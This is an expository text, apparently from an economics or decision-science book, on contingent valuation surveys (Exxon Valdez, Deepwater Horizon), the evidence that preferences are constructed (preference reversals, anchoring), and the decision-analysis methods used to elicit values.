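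The interview took 40 minutes, and interviewers spent nearly half of it explaining the situation with maps and photographs. They said that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds but threatened no bird species with extinction, and that scientists expected the populations to recover within three to five years. They then described a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker through the sound, which would prevent a second spill of this kind over the next ten years. A household would pay a one-off federal tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120. Before the vote, the interviewer read out reasons to vote against the plan, such as having more important uses for the money.

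Support fell from 67 per cent at $10 to 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120. The interviewers then asked people who had voted yes about a higher price and everyone else about a lower one. From both answers, the researchers estimated a median willingness to pay of $30 per household. Multiplying this by about 91 million English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion. The researchers had deliberately made choices that would lower the figure, such as counting "not sure" as a no and showing no pictures of oiled birds. The lowest mean that fitted the answers was $54, which would have raised the total to $4.9 billion.

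The estimate was reliable, since another organization got almost identical figures when it put the questionnaire to a new national sample two years later. What the votes meant is less clear. About 18 per cent of respondents volunteered that the oil companies should pay for the whole plan, and many of them voted no for that reason, however much they cared about the sound. Others doubted that the escort ships would work, or expected a second spill to be better or worse than the first. When Carson and colleagues adjusted statistically for these views, the median rose from $30 to $48.

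Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, and had also spent over $2 billion responding to the spill and restoring the area. Carson describes this as a settlement of about $3 billion, close to the survey's estimate. But part of that money paid for the emergency response rather than compensating for damage to nature, so the match is weak evidence that the survey was right. The Coast Guard later introduced escort ships much like those in the questionnaire, and one of them pushed a drifting tanker away from the rocks.

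### Exxon's critics and the government's panel

Exxon had paid for its own research. *Contingent valuation* (Hausman, 1993) collected papers from a conference the company sponsored, and their overall conclusion was that the method was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, then appointed a panel to judge the dispute. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, chaired the panel.

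Arrow and colleagues thought many of the criticisms plausible but rejected the claim that the surveys contain no useful information. They concluded that a good survey could give estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". They meant that judges and juries should weigh these estimates with other evidence, as they do for other kinds of damage.

The panel set demanding conditions. Researchers should interview a random sample, preferably face to face, and ask people to vote on a specific payment. They should remind people of similar places that remain undamaged and of other things they could do with the money. Respondents should be able to decline to vote, and the interviewer should ask everyone else why they voted that way. When two designs seem equally defensible, researchers should choose the one likely to give the lower figure.

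The panel put the burden of proof on whoever designs the survey. It would judge the results unreliable if many people refused to answer, if respondents misunderstood the task or disbelieved the scenario, or if the amounts they would pay did not vary enough with the size of the damage. To make the results credible, it asked researchers to publish the full questionnaire and archive their data, and suggested that both sides in a lawsuit approve the survey's main features in advance.

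Nobody can check an estimate of existence value against a market price, so the panel regarded consistency between answers as a minimum requirement. The best-known evidence against the method is inconsistency between answers.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (1992, reprinted 2010), asked people what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil with nets, so that migrating birds would not land in them and drown. One group was told that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If these sums measure what the birds are worth, saving another 198,000 birds adds only $8 to the $80 value of saving the first 2,000.

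Defenders of contingent valuation blame the questionnaire, which also described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%". Carson thinks many professional ecologists given this information would have treated the losses as much the same. The economist Michael Hanemann repeated the study with losses of 1 and 10 per cent of the population and found a sizeable difference in what people would pay.

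Researchers call this a scope test because it checks whether people will pay more for a programme with a larger scope. In a 1997 review, Carson found 30 tests in which people would pay more. In two large surveys, one about a conservation zone in Australia and the other about deposits of the pesticide DDT off Los Angeles, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger programme.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, were not persuaded by the Los Angeles result. The smaller programme there helped two obscure fish, the white croaker and the kelp bass, while the larger one also helped bald eagles and peregrine falcons. People may have offered more because they like eagles better than croakers, and would perhaps have offered as much for the eagles alone. When only the quantity changes, the effect on offers is usually small. Residents of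 four western states would pay 28 per cent more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one, and a British sample would pay 29 per cent more to prevent three times as many road injuries.

The later tests show that respondents don't always ignore scope. But a survey passes if people offer a statistically significant amount more for the larger programme, even if the increase is far too small to be plausible. Economists can't use theory alone to determine how large the increase should be, since the millionth bird may matter less than the first, and some people who welcome a few wolves would not want many. A pass makes it more likely that respondents noticed the programme's size, but gives little assurance that the amounts they offered are accurate.

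### Do the parts add up?

The economist Peter Diamond and his colleagues proposed a stricter test. Suppose people would pay £30 to save the birds on a coast and then, after paying that, another £20 to save the fish. A different group should then offer about £50 to save both.

Surveys often fail this adding-up test. In one study, people said they would pay $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when asked only about that. When people first said what they would pay for environmental protection in general and then divided that amount among causes, they gave the coast 29 cents. In 2015 William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train tested a survey about water quality in Oklahoma that other economists regarded as exemplary. The amounts people would pay for four successive improvements added up to about three times what they would pay for all four at once.

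Carson replies that the test asks too much of respondents, who have to imagine that they already have the first improvement and have already paid for it. People also fail the test with ordinary goods. In one experiment, the values students put on coffee and on pizza did not add up to the value they put on both. He also argues that whatever comes first in a sequence should get the most money, since each later purchase comes out of a smaller budget and may partly replace something already bought.

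The coffee and pizza examples show that inconsistency also occurs outside surveys about nature. But an official can't use the numbers if the total depends on how she divides up the question. Asking about ten stretches of coast separately and adding the results could give a much larger total than asking about the whole coast. Arrow and colleagues had the same worry about spending on different environmental problems, because a household that offers $50 to prevent each of many kinds of damage may end up promising more than it earns. It is safest to ask about exactly the programme the government is considering and not to add the answer to those for other programmes.

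### Would people really pay?

People can promise money in an interview without having to pay it. Researchers in Montana asked one group whether they would donate money to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked another group to donate. More people promised money than gave it, although the average promise was about as large as the average gift. Economists call this overstatement hypothetical bias. Murphy and colleagues reviewed such experiments in 2005 and found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments of 1.35, so in a typical comparison people said they would pay £135 for every £100 that others paid. A few studies had much higher ratios.

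In 1954 Paul Samuelson had predicted the opposite. If people expect to be taxed according to their answers, they have a reason to pretend that they don't care and leave the bill to others. In 2007 Richard Carson and Theodore Groves explained when neither kind of lie would help. Suppose saving the moor is worth £80 to a woman and the survey names a tax of £50. If she thinks that the government may act on the results and can make everyone pay, a yes vote raises the chance of an outcome she wants. If the moor is worth only £30 to her, a yes vote makes it more likely that she will pay £20 more than it is worth to her. In both cases she does best by answering truthfully.

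The argument depends on several conditions. The respondent must care about the result and believe that her answer might affect it, the payment must be compulsory, and the question must be a single choice that does not influence later offers. If the payment is voluntary, someone who wants the rivers protected has an incentive to promise money to encourage the fundraisers and then let others pay, which is roughly what happened in Montana. If the survey asks about a second price, the question is no longer a single choice, and respondents may suspect that the first price was not the real cost. Carson and colleagues accepted this drawback in the Exxon Valdez survey, expecting it to lower their estimate.

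Carson also cites 616 comparisons of survey estimates with estimates based on behaviour, such as how much people spend travelling to a fishing site. On average, the survey estimate was 0.89 times the behavioural one. He concedes that the published results cluster in two groups, one with ratios near 1 and the other with very large ones, as if both sides had published what suited them. Surveys predicted the vote well in the few cases where researchers could compare them with a real ballot on the same question.

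These results are good reason to trust a well-designed vote about a park or a fishing river. For existence value, there is usually no behaviour to compare the votes with, so the case for trusting them rests mainly on Carson and Groves's argument. That argument shows that respondents have no reason to lie, but it assumes that they know what the moor is worth to them. Respondents also have little reason to work that out, since one answer in a thousand is very unlikely to decide anything.

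### Paying and accepting

If an oil company damages a public coast, the correct measure of the loss is the smallest sum the public would accept as compensation. Researchers nearly always ask instead what people would pay to prevent a similar spill. Arrow and colleagues recommended this because it gives the lower figure and people tend to make unrealistic demands when asked about compensation.

John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people demanded on average about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The gap was about as large when real money changed hands, so hypothetical questions alone don't explain it.

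People may demand more to give something up than they would pay for it. The economic explanation is that they can't pay more than they have, but they can demand any amount. Hanemann showed that the gap can be large when nothing else on sale could replace the thing. Someone who loses a heat pad can buy another for the same price, but nobody can buy a replacement for an extinct species. The psychological explanation comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of choice, in which people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. They therefore value a coast more highly when they think of it as already theirs.

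Both explanations imply that the figure depends on who owns the coast to begin with. If the public has a right to clean beaches, the company owes what people would accept as compensation. If the company has a right to run the risk, the public has to pay it to stop. A survey can estimate either sum, but which one applies is a legal question.

### Attitudes with a dollar sign

Kahneman and colleagues argue that better questionnaires won't solve the problem of scope, because most respondents are using dollars to express how strongly they feel, not to state an economic preference. Someone who hears about birds drowning in oil pictures one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked. Her distress determines the amount she says she would pay, and the number of birds hardly affects it.

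Their main evidence comes from 1,441 visitors to a science museum in San Francisco, who judged brief descriptions of 37 public problems. Some said what they would pay for a solution, and others rated the importance of the problem, their political support for acting, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The four measures ranked the problems in much the same order, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.87. Each measure's estimated correlation with itself (its reliability) was only 0.85 to 0.90, so asking about money produced nearly the same ranking as asking about importance.

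They also found that the ranking of two problems by importance could reverse when people were asked to consider both. Among people who rated a problem before hearing of any other, damage to coral reefs had an average importance of 3.78 and a cancer that affects the elderly had 3.24. Among people who heard about the other problem first and were asked to consider both, the reefs averaged 3.62 and the cancer 4.26. The reefs seem important among environmental problems, but less so when compared with a human illness.

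The similar rankings do not prove much, since people with ordinary economic preferences would also pay more for what they think is more important. The weak response to quantity is better evidence, because it is easier to explain if people are answering from a feeling about one bird than from a considered judgement about 200,000. On this view, the surveys can still show which problems people care about most, but the dollar totals mean little.

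### Deepwater Horizon

After BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, some 134 million gallons of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico, about twelve times as much as the Exxon Valdez had released. NOAA commissioned another national survey. A large team, including four of the six researchers who had written the Exxon Valdez study, spent more than three years designing it. Between October 2013 and July 2014, interviewers questioned 3,656 adults at home, with a response rate of 48 per cent.

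To convince people that their answers mattered, the team sent each household a letter from the Department of Commerce about the survey's importance for policy. Interviewers said that another spill would happen within 15 years unless the government acted, and described a programme that would completely prevent the damage. A random half of the sample heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The other half also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The table gives the percentage who voted for the programme.

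| One-off tax | $15 | $65 | $135 | $265 | $435 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter list of damage | 52.2 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Longer list of damage | 57.7 | 48.8 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 28.1 |

Support fell as the tax rose, and at every tax level more people voted to prevent the longer list than the shorter one. Using the cautious method described above, the researchers estimated that households would pay an average of at least $136 to prevent the shorter list and $153 to prevent the longer one. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gives $17.2 billion.

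The survey passed its scope test, but the dolphins, corals, snails, fish and turtles together added only $17, less than twice the standard error of the difference. Because the lists contained different animals, the result is open to the same objection as the Los Angeles study. The total also depends heavily on the people who voted yes at the highest price, $435. They were 28.1 per cent of the group asked about that price, and they contribute $122 (0.281 × $435) to the mean, about four fifths of it. If many of them were expressing support for the Gulf and would not have paid $435, the total is much too high. The median for the longer list lies between $15 and $65, so using the median, as the Exxon Valdez study did, would have given less than half as much.

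BP settled in April 2016 for $20.8 billion, of which $8.8 billion was for damage to natural resources. The negotiations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey contributed.

### What courts and agencies accept

American courts accept that losing existence value is a real loss. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court held that governments can recover money for lost existence value if they can measure it reliably, and that the department was wrong to rank contingent valuation below every other method. In 1992 a federal court in Utah rejected a proposed settlement over polluted groundwater, partly because it omitted existence value. But Exxon and BP both settled, so no court ruled on whether the surveys in their cases were good enough.

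NOAA's rules of 1996 let the officials who sue on the public's behalf include existence value. The rules also direct them to consider measuring the loss by how much new marsh would make up for the marsh that the oil killed. This avoids putting a price on what was lost, though it works poorly when nothing similar can replace it. It also assumes that the public would regard the new marsh as fair compensation, which is a claim about what people value.

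Agencies use contingent valuation much more often to assess policies than to sue polluters. The Environmental Protection Agency used it in the 1990s to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act. In 2017, economists published guidelines that are fuller than the NOAA panel's and also cover surveys that ask people to choose among several programmes with different features and costs. The method is still disputed. Carson argues that an agency without a survey will in effect value the wilderness at zero. Hausman answered in 2012 that having no number was still better than using one from contingent valuation, because respondents were largely making up their answers on the spot.

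In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to withdraw its 2023 instructions for cost-benefit analysis and restore those of 2003. Under the 2003 instructions, agencies should prefer evidence from real choices over surveys, other things being equal. They may still use surveys, including surveys of existence value, but should check that the questions went beyond general attitudes and that respondents would pay more for a programme that offered more.

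## Whether preferences exist before the question is asked

Hausman's complaint that respondents were largely making up their answers repeated a charge that psychologists had made against all kinds of value surveys about thirty years earlier. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it while answering or choosing rather than retrieving it from memory. If a woman's preference between saving a moor and keeping £50 is constructed, even a careful survey cannot measure what it was before the interview, because she had not yet formed it.

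Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Knowing What You Want*, called it "an article of faith" among researchers that people have fairly well-defined opinions about what is desirable, which careful questions can bring out unaltered. The three psychologists doubted this for complex or unfamiliar issues. Few people have considered how much extra risk of cancer in twenty years' time they would accept to dye their hair, and many would not know where to begin. On other questions people hold two firm views that conflict, for example that free speech is inviolable and that authoritarian movements should not have it. An interviewer affects what such people say by deciding which options to mention, what to call them and which considerations to bring up. Moran and Taylor thought, for philosophical reasons, that people make up their minds when asked what they value. The psychologists added that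 the wording can influence what they decide, and that no interviewer can avoid this entirely.

In a 1991 article subtitled "Is There Anything in There?", Fischhoff described a range of positions on whether people have preferences before they are asked. At one end, people already have a value for any question, so the researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other, they have a few basic values, such as wanting their children to be safe, and must derive answers to more specific questions from these. In between, people have partly worked-out views that give them part of an answer.

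Different positions can be right for different topics. Fischhoff expected people to have ready values when they know the subject, have a stake in it, have heard others discuss it and have lived with the consequences. A patient who has alternated between two painkillers for years probably has a ready preference between them. If someone asks her what deep-water corals are worth to her, she must construct a specific preference from more basic values, as *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) describes. Researchers who assume that she has a ready answer about the corals may report a precise figure for a question she barely understood. They may also wrongly assume that she has no preference between the painkillers, spend an hour helping her to think, and talk her out of a view she already held.

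### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The best-known evidence for construction comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise loses 100.
- The long shot gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise loses 150.

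In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student had been offered two bets that would each win about 385 points per play on average. He had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times. But when asked for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he had named 400 points for the safe bet every time, and 500, then 650, then 550 for the long shot. His prices ranked the bets in the opposite order from his choices, which psychologists call a preference reversal.

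This inconsistency could cost him money. Suppose the experimenter sells him the long shot for 550 points, which he says it is worth. She then exchanges it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buys the safe bet back for 400. He has lost 150 points, owns neither bet, and by his stated preferences should be willing to repeat the trades.

In the largest of the three experiments, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and named selling prices about an hour later, without playing for real. The table breaks down their answers to six pairs.

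| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet. They described their preferences as just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether careless answers could explain the table. Suppose that a fraction p of the students' true preferences favour the safe bet, and that students make random mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The four percentages then determine p:

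p × (1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / [(0.085 + 0.459) − (0.425 + 0.031)] ≈ 0.29

But p × (1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is 0.5. No value of p fits these answers, so random mistakes around a single preference cannot have produced them.

The psychologists attribute this to people using different methods for the two tasks. To set a price, a student starts from the prize, which is already an amount of money, and reduces it to allow for the risk. He usually reduces it too little, which inflates the price far more for a long shot with a large prize. When choosing, he can compare the two chances of winning directly. One student said he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when bidding, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

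In the third experiment, 14 students played for money after long individual instruction, and 11 of them still reversed their preferences at least once. The experimenters then tried to talk 11 of the students out of their inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how a cycle of trades could lose them points. The other two insisted that their original answers showed how they felt.

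### What survived the economists' attempt to get rid of it

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this work as evidence about economic behaviour. In 1979 they listed thirteen possible explanations, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to rule out as many as possible. When students had chosen the safe bet, they still put the higher price on the long shot in 56 per cent of cases if they received a flat fee, and in 70 per cent if they played for real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic had meanwhile found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

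Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, located the inconsistency more precisely. They gave 184 people at the University of Warwick a long shot with a 25 per cent chance of £50 and a safe bet with an 80 per cent chance of £12. Participants chose between each bet and guaranteed sums from £4 to £11, facing each choice four times, spread across the session. Someone who usually takes the long shot over £6, but usually takes £7 over the long shot, values it at between £6 and £7. The values inferred this way contradicted only 13 people's direct choices between the two bets.

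The same people also stated values directly, by moving a slider to the sum at which they would stop preferring the bet. On this measure, 118 of them reversed their preference, all but one in the usual direction. Eighty-five valued the long shot at more than £12, even though on all eight occasions they had chosen the safe bet, which could never pay more than £12. People's choices implied an average value of £6.55 for the long shot, compared with £18.32 on the slider.

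Each method gave consistent results. People who gave one long shot a high value on the slider tended to do the same for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the slider values for a long shot correlated at only 0.17 with the values inferred from choices about the same bet. A researcher who used only the slider would have found it highly reliable and had no reason to doubt it. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which method reveals the true preference.

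So people chose between bets fairly consistently, and the inconsistency arose when they had to name a sum of money. This supports the advice of Arrow and Solow's panel to have respondents vote on a fixed price instead of naming their own. But the interviewer then has to mention a price, which respondents may take as a hint.

### Prices from a social security number

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested how much a meaningless price can affect what people will pay. They showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, so a student whose number ended in 79 considered paying $79. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing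 that they might really have to buy it.

The fifth of students with the highest starting numbers would pay an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16.09 for the fifth with the lowest. For a cordless trackball, the averages were $26.18 and $8.64. Psychologists call the influence of a starting number anchoring. Yet almost every student offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that people set prices sensibly in relation to a first price that may itself be arbitrary.

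Many tests of survey answers would not detect the influence of an irrelevant number. A respondent who offers more for 20,000 birds than for 2,000 passes a scope test even if such a number determined both offers. The sensible order also held only within each student's own answers. Students with high numbers would pay more for the trackball than students with low numbers would for the keyboard, so selling to the highest bidder would have allocated the goods partly by social security number.

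The students may not have known what such products were worth and taken the number as a clue. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues had other students price an unpleasant noise after listening to it for 30 seconds, so that these students knew what they were pricing. Those who first considered hearing it again for 50 cents later demanded about 60 cents on average, while those who first considered 10 cents demanded about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

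Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and reported in 2014 that the effect was weaker and not statistically significant. They also explained why readers should be cautious about any surprising first result. Suppose that one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, that experiments detect 80 per cent of the true ones, and that 5 per cent of the false ones appear significant by chance. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 true and 45 false ones will then produce significant results, so only 64 per cent of the significant results will be correct. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis had found very weak anchoring of prices for everyday goods. When Maniadis and other colleagues combined 53 studies in 2021, they found a moderate average effect. Irrelevant numbers probably do shift the prices people state, but are unlikely to triple them.

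### Discovering what one likes

Plott came to think that the experiments had tested people too early. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, published in 1996, people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to take care before they can act on them. Their first responses to a new task are impulsive. With experience their choices become more consistent, and eventually they also consider how others will reason. Similarly, a patient with a new painkiller might change the dose several times before settling on the balance of relief and drowsiness that suits her.

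Experienced traders provide the best evidence for Plott's view. In 2003 List described an experiment with 148 people at a sports-card show. He gave each person one of two souvenirs of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If owning a thing did not make people value it more, about half should have accepted. Among professional dealers 45 per cent did, compared with 23 per cent of ordinary visitors. Of the visitors who normally made at least six trades a month, 47 per cent swapped, compared with only 7 per cent of the rest. People who are happy to part with things may be more likely to become traders, but in a later experiment List randomly induced some collectors to trade more, and they too became less reluctant to swap. With Jonathan Alevy and Craig Landry, he also found that irrelevant numbers influenced some inexperienced buyers at such markets, but found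 no sign of this among experienced buyers.

Practice reduces preference reversals too. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu put students through the cycle of trades that made them lose money when their preferences reversed, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. The students may have discovered what they preferred, or they may only have learned to name prices that nobody could exploit.

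Markets can also shape what people want. In repeated auctions that Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden described in 2003, people's bids moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. Ariely and colleagues had groups of students compete for payment to hear the noise. Bids within each group converged, but groups that had started from a high number still ended with higher prices. An observer who saw only one group would have concluded that practice had revealed what the noise was worth. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls that Kahneman rejected Plott's hypothesis but later endorsed policies meant to help people act on their "true" preferences. Those policies seem to require a very similar hypothesis.

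Experience helps outside markets as well. In 1988 Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found that people rated minced beef more favourably when it was labelled 75 per cent lean than when it was labelled 25 per cent fat, but the difference shrank once they had tasted it. Similarly, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found that support for letting an extremist group hold a rally depended on whether people had heard an argument about free speech or one about public safety. Those who heard both tended to side with whichever value they already held.

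Strong feelings are a less dependable protection against the influence of how a question is asked. In 1988, Jon Krosnick and Howard Schuman examined 27 experiments on the wording, form and order of survey questions. People who called their attitude important, or felt certain of it, were mostly as easy to influence as everyone else.

Governments would find it hard to defend a survey with Plott's hypothesis, because they usually commission surveys about things that people cannot practise choosing. The retired teacher in Ohio, for example, will not get repeated chances to pay to protect sea otters and learn whether she paid too much.

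### No fact, a range, or a fact after a good process

If there is no fact to measure on unfamiliar questions, the procedure should determine people's answers, and even the order of their preferences should change with it. People who start from different numbers should keep giving different answers however much they learn and practise. The survey answers about the Alaskan coast come close to this pattern, since they fell from dollars to cents when people had to divide a budget between the coast and other environmental causes. Some of that fall is reasonable, because the second question drew attention to other uses for the money, but neither answer alone could support a damages claim.

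A more moderate conclusion is that there is a fact about what a person values, but it is a range rather than an exact figure. Answers then vary with the method, but sensible methods all give answers within the same limits and agree on which of two options is worth more when the difference is large. The two Warwick bets show that the width of the range can vary. The two methods gave average values of £8.18 and £8.87 for the safe bet, a gap of 69 pence, while their averages for the long shot differed by nearly £12.

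A range is often enough for a decision. The official considering the pain drug has to know whether an extra year of life is worth more or less than 20 pain-free years. If every defensible method gives an answer between 3 and 12, she can fund the drug without knowing which method is best. If the answers run from 10 to 40, her decision depends on the choice of method, and she should say so when she publishes it.

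People may also form a definite preference only after a good process of deliberation. On this view, their first answers are poor evidence, but they settle on lasting answers once they have learned about the subject and faced the difficult comparisons. An official could test this by giving half of a random sample a high starting number and the other half a low one, then dividing each half between two well-designed deliberation processes. If all four groups end up close together and are still there a month later, their answers deserve to count as what informed people value. If the starting numbers no longer affect the answers but the two processes lead to different ones, each process has helped to create the preference it measured. If the starting numbers still affect the answers, either neither process is good enough or there was no preference to find.

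Even full agreement between the groups would not show that Plott was right to say that people discover their preferences, because the groups would also agree if every good process created the same preference. The official does not need to settle which is true, since either way she has an answer that does not depend on how people were asked.

The evidence best supports the view that people already have a range of values in mind for familiar things such as keyboards, bets and painkillers, and the range should be narrower for people with more experience. When respondents are asked about existence value or illnesses they have never had, a first answer given in a few minutes shows little more than which way they lean.

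### A building code for preferences

In 1999 John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed that researchers who cannot compare a constructed preference with a true one should judge it by how the respondent built it. They wanted a "building code" for preferences that would let researchers identify faulty construction, as an inspector can identify inadequate foundations even though no single design is correct for the site.

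Under such a code, researchers look for particular faults. A respondent may think only of the objective mentioned in the question, so the interviewer should help her list what else matters to her in the decision. She may also avoid a painful comparison by basing her answer on a single consideration, or adjust the first number she heard. To detect either problem, a researcher can ask for the same judgement in two ways, for instance as a choice and as a price, and have the respondent reconcile the answers. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, had already proposed replacing the usual willingness-to-pay question with a method that helps people construct their values part by part.

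For the pain drug, the code would rule out a telephone poll that gives people thirty seconds to put a figure on a pain-free year. It would favour an interview in which respondents learn what chronic pain prevents people from doing, consider several trade-offs between relief and length of life, and see where their answers conflict. Outsiders can check most of these steps in a transcript, which makes the result more credible than a number alone.

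Whoever writes the code also influences the result, because they decide which objectives a respondent should consider and how much information about pain is enough. A manufacturer of painkillers would decide differently from a cancer charity. Two groups of citizens could also follow the same code and still disagree about how many pain-free years an extra year of life is worth. The inspector would have to approve both answers, so the official would again have a range of values.

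## Structured interviews and public deliberation

Researchers can use Payne, Bettman and Schkade's building code to look for faults in a constructed preference, but they also need a procedure for the interview itself. For this they can use decision analysis, in which an analyst helps a person or small group work through a choice in parts. In public deliberation, citizens meet to question experts and argue with one another. Both methods record a judgement only after people have spent hours or days on it.

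### Taking a choice apart

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard method of decision analysis in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The analyst helps people list their objectives, separate ends from means, score each option, weight the objectives and check the answers for contradictions.

Suppose the woman with back pain is choosing a treatment. She wants fewer days in pain, an experienced surgeon, a low risk of complications and to need as little help at home as possible. The analyst asks why each of these matters. She wants an experienced surgeon only because that lowers the risk of complications. The surgeon's experience is therefore a means to safety, and keeping it on the list would count safety twice.

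Keeney later advised people to list their objectives before they look at the options. Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, give the example of someone who receives an attractive job offer by email. Most people would compare it with their present job. Keeney would advise them to ask first what they want from any job, which may lead them to look for a third option.

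The woman's doctor describes several treatments, and she narrows them down to the drug and an operation. On each objective, the worst result on the doctor's list scores 0 and the best scores 1.

| Objective | Worst to best | Drug | Drug's score | Operation | Operation's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pain-free days a month | 0 to 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Risk of a serious complication | 10% to 0% | 1% | 0.9 | 7% | 0.3 |
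| Weeks of help at home | 10 to 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.1 |

These scores treat every extra pain-free day as equally valuable, which the analyst should check with her.

To find the weights, the analyst asks her to imagine a treatment with the worst result on everything. If she could move one result from worst to best, which would she choose? She chooses the ten pain-free days, and the analyst gives that improvement a rating of 100. Compared with that, she rates removing the risk of complications at 60 and avoiding ten weeks of help at 40. Dividing each rating by their sum, 200, gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This is called swing weighting, because she judges the swing from worst to best. The totals are:

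drug: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.47

operation: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.51

The operation scores slightly higher, although she had said she would rather take the drug, so the analyst looks for the reason. Her ratings imply that ten pain-free days are exactly as good as the other two improvements together, since 60 + 40 = 100. If she disagrees, she should change a rating. Adding up the scores also assumes that the value of one improvement doesn't depend on the others, but she may mind needing help much less when she isn't in pain. The drug would score higher if the weight on pain relief were below about 0.46, with the other two weights in the same proportion to each other. Her answers therefore don't clearly favour either treatment.

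### Weights depend on the range

The weight of 0.5 applies to ten pain-free days a month, not to pain relief in general. If the doctor adds a treatment that offers 20 extra days, the scale for pain runs from 0 to 20, so the drug scores 0.1 and the operation 0.4. The swing is now twice as large, and if every day is worth the same, its rating should rise from 100 to 200. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* explains that the ideal correction is the ratio of the new range to the old. With this correction, the totals are 0.31 for the drug and 0.34 for the operation, so the operation is still ahead. But if she keeps her old weights, the drug wins by 0.42 to 0.31, although neither treatment has changed.

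Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two weighting methods and found that people adjusted their weights to the range of outcomes by less than the theory requires. Fischer (1995) found that the range made no difference when people simply rated the importance of each objective. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people have a plausible range in mind when they call something important, and see no reason to change their answer when an odd option is added to the list. An analyst who doesn't know what range they had in mind still can't use their weights, so it is safer to fix the range at the start and state it in every question.

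### The objectives people forget

An analyst can only weight objectives that somebody has mentioned. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered, and marked which of these matched something they had written. On average, the 62 students with usable answers ticked 7.6 objectives they had not listed and 6.0 they had.

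People often forgot objectives that they considered important. In a second study, 70 executives studying for a business degree chose their ten most important objectives and ranked them about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five per cent had failed to list the one they ranked first. More time to think did not help much. In a third study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think and a reminder to keep thinking, but on average they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives that they later ticked. They rated the missed objectives at 6.8 out of 9 for importance and their own at 7.4.

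The master list may have created some of these concerns, since it is easy to tick anything that sounds sensible. But the students did not rate everything as important. They gave only 2.9 to an objective about mentoring other employees, which the researchers had added as a check.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives when researchers showed them the names of broad categories, or told them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. An interviewer can use these prompts before showing a full list, and should record which objectives came from the list.

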